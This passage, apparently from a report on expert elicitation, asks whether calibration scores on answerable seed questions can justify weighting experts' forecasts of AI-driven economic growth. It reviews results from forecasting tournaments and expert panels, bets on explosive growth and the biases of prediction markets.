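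Under the table's assumptions, a panel would need about 50 questions on four subjects, or about 26 on eight, to reach the 20 independent seeds in Cooke's rule of thumb. If the analyst uses 70% of the seeds to set the weights and keeps at least eight to test them, as Cooke advises, the panel needs a similar number, 27.

So a panel on AI should plan for 25 to 30 seed questions spread across about eight subjects, two or three times the usual number. Recording each question's subject, country and period takes almost no effort and would let the analyst estimate the design effect afterwards. The experts would need more time than the two hours the growth economists gave, but Karger and colleagues' respondents spent about eight hours on their survey without answering any seed questions.

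## Does skill on answerable questions carry over to AI's long-run effects?

Thirty seed questions could show by the end of 2027 which economists judge their own uncertainty well about cotton mills, data centres and trials of AI assistants. They would not show who is right about growth in the 2040s. An analyst who uses the scores to weight forecasts that far ahead has to believe four things:

1. The scores reflect a lasting skill and not mainly luck.
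2. Someone who has the skill on one subject also has it on others.
3. The skill lasts when the forecast is for decades ahead instead of months.
4. It lasts even if AI takes the economy off its historical path.

The evidence for a lasting skill is fairly good in risk analysis, where the performance of experts on Cooke's panels usually differed by more than chance would explain. It is weak for growth economists, whose calibration scores on Resources for the Future's test looked much like what chance would produce. Researchers have tested the other three claims far less.

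### From world politics to AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Superforecasters had mostly shown their skill on questions about world politics, so the fact that they matched specialists in the specialists' own fields is good evidence that their skill is general.

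That skill did not help them with AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
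| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four outcomes were independent, the specialists' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, a ratio of 65 in the specialists' favour. But improvements in language models explain all four outcomes. If the four questions amount to one test, the ratio is only about three.

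Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Scoring experts only on seed questions about AI would therefore favor those who are optimistic about technology, though the same optimism would have lowered their scores on hydrogen.

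Individual participants also did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

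### A monthly test of AI forecasters

A better source of scores is now developing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who have answered monthly questions about AI since June 2025. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

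Many of the questions ask for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. These give four bins with a probability of 25% each, so an analyst could calculate a calibration score with the classical model's formula. With ten answers, the expected number of true values in each bin would be 2.5, compared with 0.5 in each outer bin of the usual format, so the chi-square approximation would work better. But the score would not show whether an expert can judge a one-in-twenty chance, an ability that matters most for explosive growth.

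Some questions would make poor seeds. For example, one asks which scenario of AI progress the panel will say in 2030 that the world has reached, and an expert could answer it well by predicting colleagues' opinions. The institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error involving the use of the panel's opinion to settle this question.

The institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel by late 2026, but several forecasts can already be checked against outcomes. One panellist, Benjamin Todd, checked some of them in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which is the source for most of the outcomes below.

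| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | By the end of 2026, experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
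| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The panel's error on AI-assisted work is smaller than it looks. Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel a starting value of 2% for November 2024, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. People who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double, but it rose by about two-fifths.

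Forecasts on the software tasks question quickly went out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and before it closed METR published a result close to the year-end forecasts.

Forecasts of AI's achievements in mathematics were less accurate. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd put the chance at 7% for the period to December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems.

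Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was about right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split between AI and the economy in 69 resolved questions from an older tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the overestimate could easily be due to chance. Their average log score, which is higher when forecasters give the true value a higher probability, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site. Accuracy on other subjects evidently did not carry over fully to AI.

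People who expected fast AI progress do well on these records, but the records are little evidence yet of who understands the economy, because nearly everybody expected small economic effects by now. Moll and Imas would probably do well on the AI questions too, since they expect capabilities to keep growing explosively. The bulls would do equally well, even though the two sides disagree about growth.

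*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same experts over time may also identify those who update most appropriately. In the spring of 2026 the panel again rated AI's likely importance by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Over about nine months, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had, and they raised their ratings more. That looks like learning from mistakes, although nobody will know until 2040 whether they raised them enough.

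### Forecasts decades ahead

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how much respected analysts disagreed about the Cold War. Tetlock spent much of his career checking such people's forecasts. In 2023 he and three colleagues published a study of probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

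The study gives some support to using short-run scores for long-run questions on the same subject. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, and AI might make growth change fast. The US survey panel is a less encouraging example, because its ranges for growth were too narrow for forecasts more than a year ahead but not for shorter ones.

The institute compared 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks, such as the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. Nobody knows who is right about 2100, so this doesn't test whether skill carries over to long-run questions. It does suggest that weighting participants by near-term accuracy would have changed the combined long-run forecast little, apart from noise.

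The result would have been more informative if participants had differed more in skill, or if more of the 38 questions had concerned AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

### When the economy has no precedent

Tournament participants gave the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The organisers then shared each side's arguments and offered rewards for predicting the other side's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each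 other's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rightly stay near their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI. In that case, a seed test would help only if it showed whose starting beliefs about economic change are better, and there are very few such changes to ask about.

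A record as a superforecaster does not establish skill at forecasting AI's long-run effects, since superforecasters can disagree widely about them. One superforecaster who took Karger and colleagues' survey describes his answers in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). His median forecast for American growth from 2030 to 2050, from a parallel survey, was 32% a year, with a 10th percentile of 11%. The superforecasters' median for the late 2040s was 2.5%. At 2.5% a year, the economy grows by about two-thirds in twenty years, and at 32% it becomes about 260 times as large.

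Economists who expect 2.5% growth are extending a century-long trend, and people who expect explosive growth are extending the recent trend in AI progress. Extending the trend was hard to beat in the tournament, so ordinary seed questions would favour people who habitually do that. Those questions can't show which trend will continue if the two are incompatible.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, doubts that success in forecasting AI trends transfers to the economy. People earned their reputations by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Nardo reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. One person's predictions are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Prieto's finding that forecasters' errors differed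 between benchmarks and other subjects.

### Scoring AI progress and the economy separately

An analyst can split the problem so that people need skill only on their own part of it. AI specialists would forecast how far AI will get, and economists would forecast what growth would follow from each level of progress. The analyst would score each group on its own seeds, then combine the answers:

chance of growth above 10% = sum over scenarios of (chance of the scenario × chance of growth above 10% in that scenario)

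The table shows how much the rapid scenario contributes to expected growth in the late 2040s. The columns use the economists' average estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 (14%) and the bullish superforecaster's estimate (49%).

| Chance of growth above 10% if AI advances rapidly | Rapid progress 14% likely | Rapid progress 49% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' pooled forecast, 5.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
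| AI experts' pooled forecast, 10.4% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Someone whose median is 10% growth, 50% | 7% | 24.5% |

The result increases 3.5-fold across the table and tenfold from the top row to the bottom. Forecasts of AI progress are the easier ones to score, but scoring them would resolve the smaller part of this disagreement.

Only one of the three scenarios can come true, so at least two of each expert's three conditional forecasts will never be scored. Experts' forecasts differ most for the rapid scenario, which economists think is the least likely. A careless forecast for a scenario with a 14% chance has an 86% chance of never being scored.

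Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when they resolve. Suppose a financial crash in 2027 stops companies buying chips. AI would then progress slowly and economic growth would be low, but the crash would have caused both. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) suggests adding such causes as further conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

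AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. They have also underestimated AI. Earlier in 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. To study causal forecasts, the institute's researchers are using the computer game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with an economy.

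The bullish superforecaster thinks the split works for the next few years but not for ten or more, because very capable AI could start and run new companies. How fast AI spreads would then depend on how capable it is, and economists' experience of slow adoption by existing firms would be a poor guide. If he is right, an economist could do well on every seed question about adoption in the 2020s and still misjudge the rapid scenario.

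### Bets and prediction markets

People can also show what they believe by risking money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, the nearly 16% rise would not count, because 104 is only 4% above the old peak.

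At odds of four to one, each side breaks even if the chance is 20%. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below, but it doesn't show by how much. The 20% threshold is itself approximate, because the stakes keep up with inflation but earn no interest, nobody has set the money aside, and a winner might value money less in a much richer world.

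The most likely result, that the growth never comes, would also be only weak evidence about which side was right. Suppose optimists give the growth a 30% chance and sceptics give it 3%. If it never comes, the sceptics gave that outcome a 97% chance and the optimists 70%, so the evidence favours the sceptics by only about 1.4 to one. If it does come, the evidence favours the optimists by ten to one.

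*Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, on whether world output will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. World energy use can meet the condition instead, in case GDP figures miss part of the change. The economist Bryan Caplan offers to take Sanders's side, though he admits that he seems likely to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI. He evidently does not think that being wrong about AI's abilities makes him wrong about growth. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another long bet, which lasts until the end of 2044.

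Prediction markets combine many such bets into a price. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as forecast, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

Long horizons distort prediction-market prices. If savings earn 4% a year, a trader in 2026 who is certain of an outcome should pay only 39 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 2050. If an outcome is priced at 5 cents, a trader who thinks it impossible would have to tie up 95 cents for 24 years to earn 5 cents. Few people would bother, so the price of an unlikely outcome can stay too high. Paying interest on stakes would reduce both problems. Conditional contracts also have to refund traders when the condition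 fails, which Alexander gives as one reason markets have been slow to offer them.

### How much skill has to carry over?

Weighting forecasters by skill can be worthwhile even when that skill may not carry over. Suppose the seed questions correctly identify the better of the two very unequal forecasters, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.2. Weighting helps if that skill carries over to the long-run question. If it doesn't, and the two are equally good at forecasting AI's effects, weighting loses some of the benefit of averaging.

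| Weight on the better seed performer | Change in error if the skill carries over | Change in error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −26% | +5% |
| 0.95 | −41% | +24% |

The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of carry-over is about 37% for a weight of 0.95, and about 17% for a weight of 0.7. Compared with 0.95, a weight of 0.7 keeps more than half of the possible gain and risks about a fifth of the loss. With forecasters as similar as Priya and Tom, there would be little to gain in either case. These calculations leave out the worst possibility, which is that people who do best on questions about the present do worse than others when the pattern breaks. No seed question from the present can rule this out.
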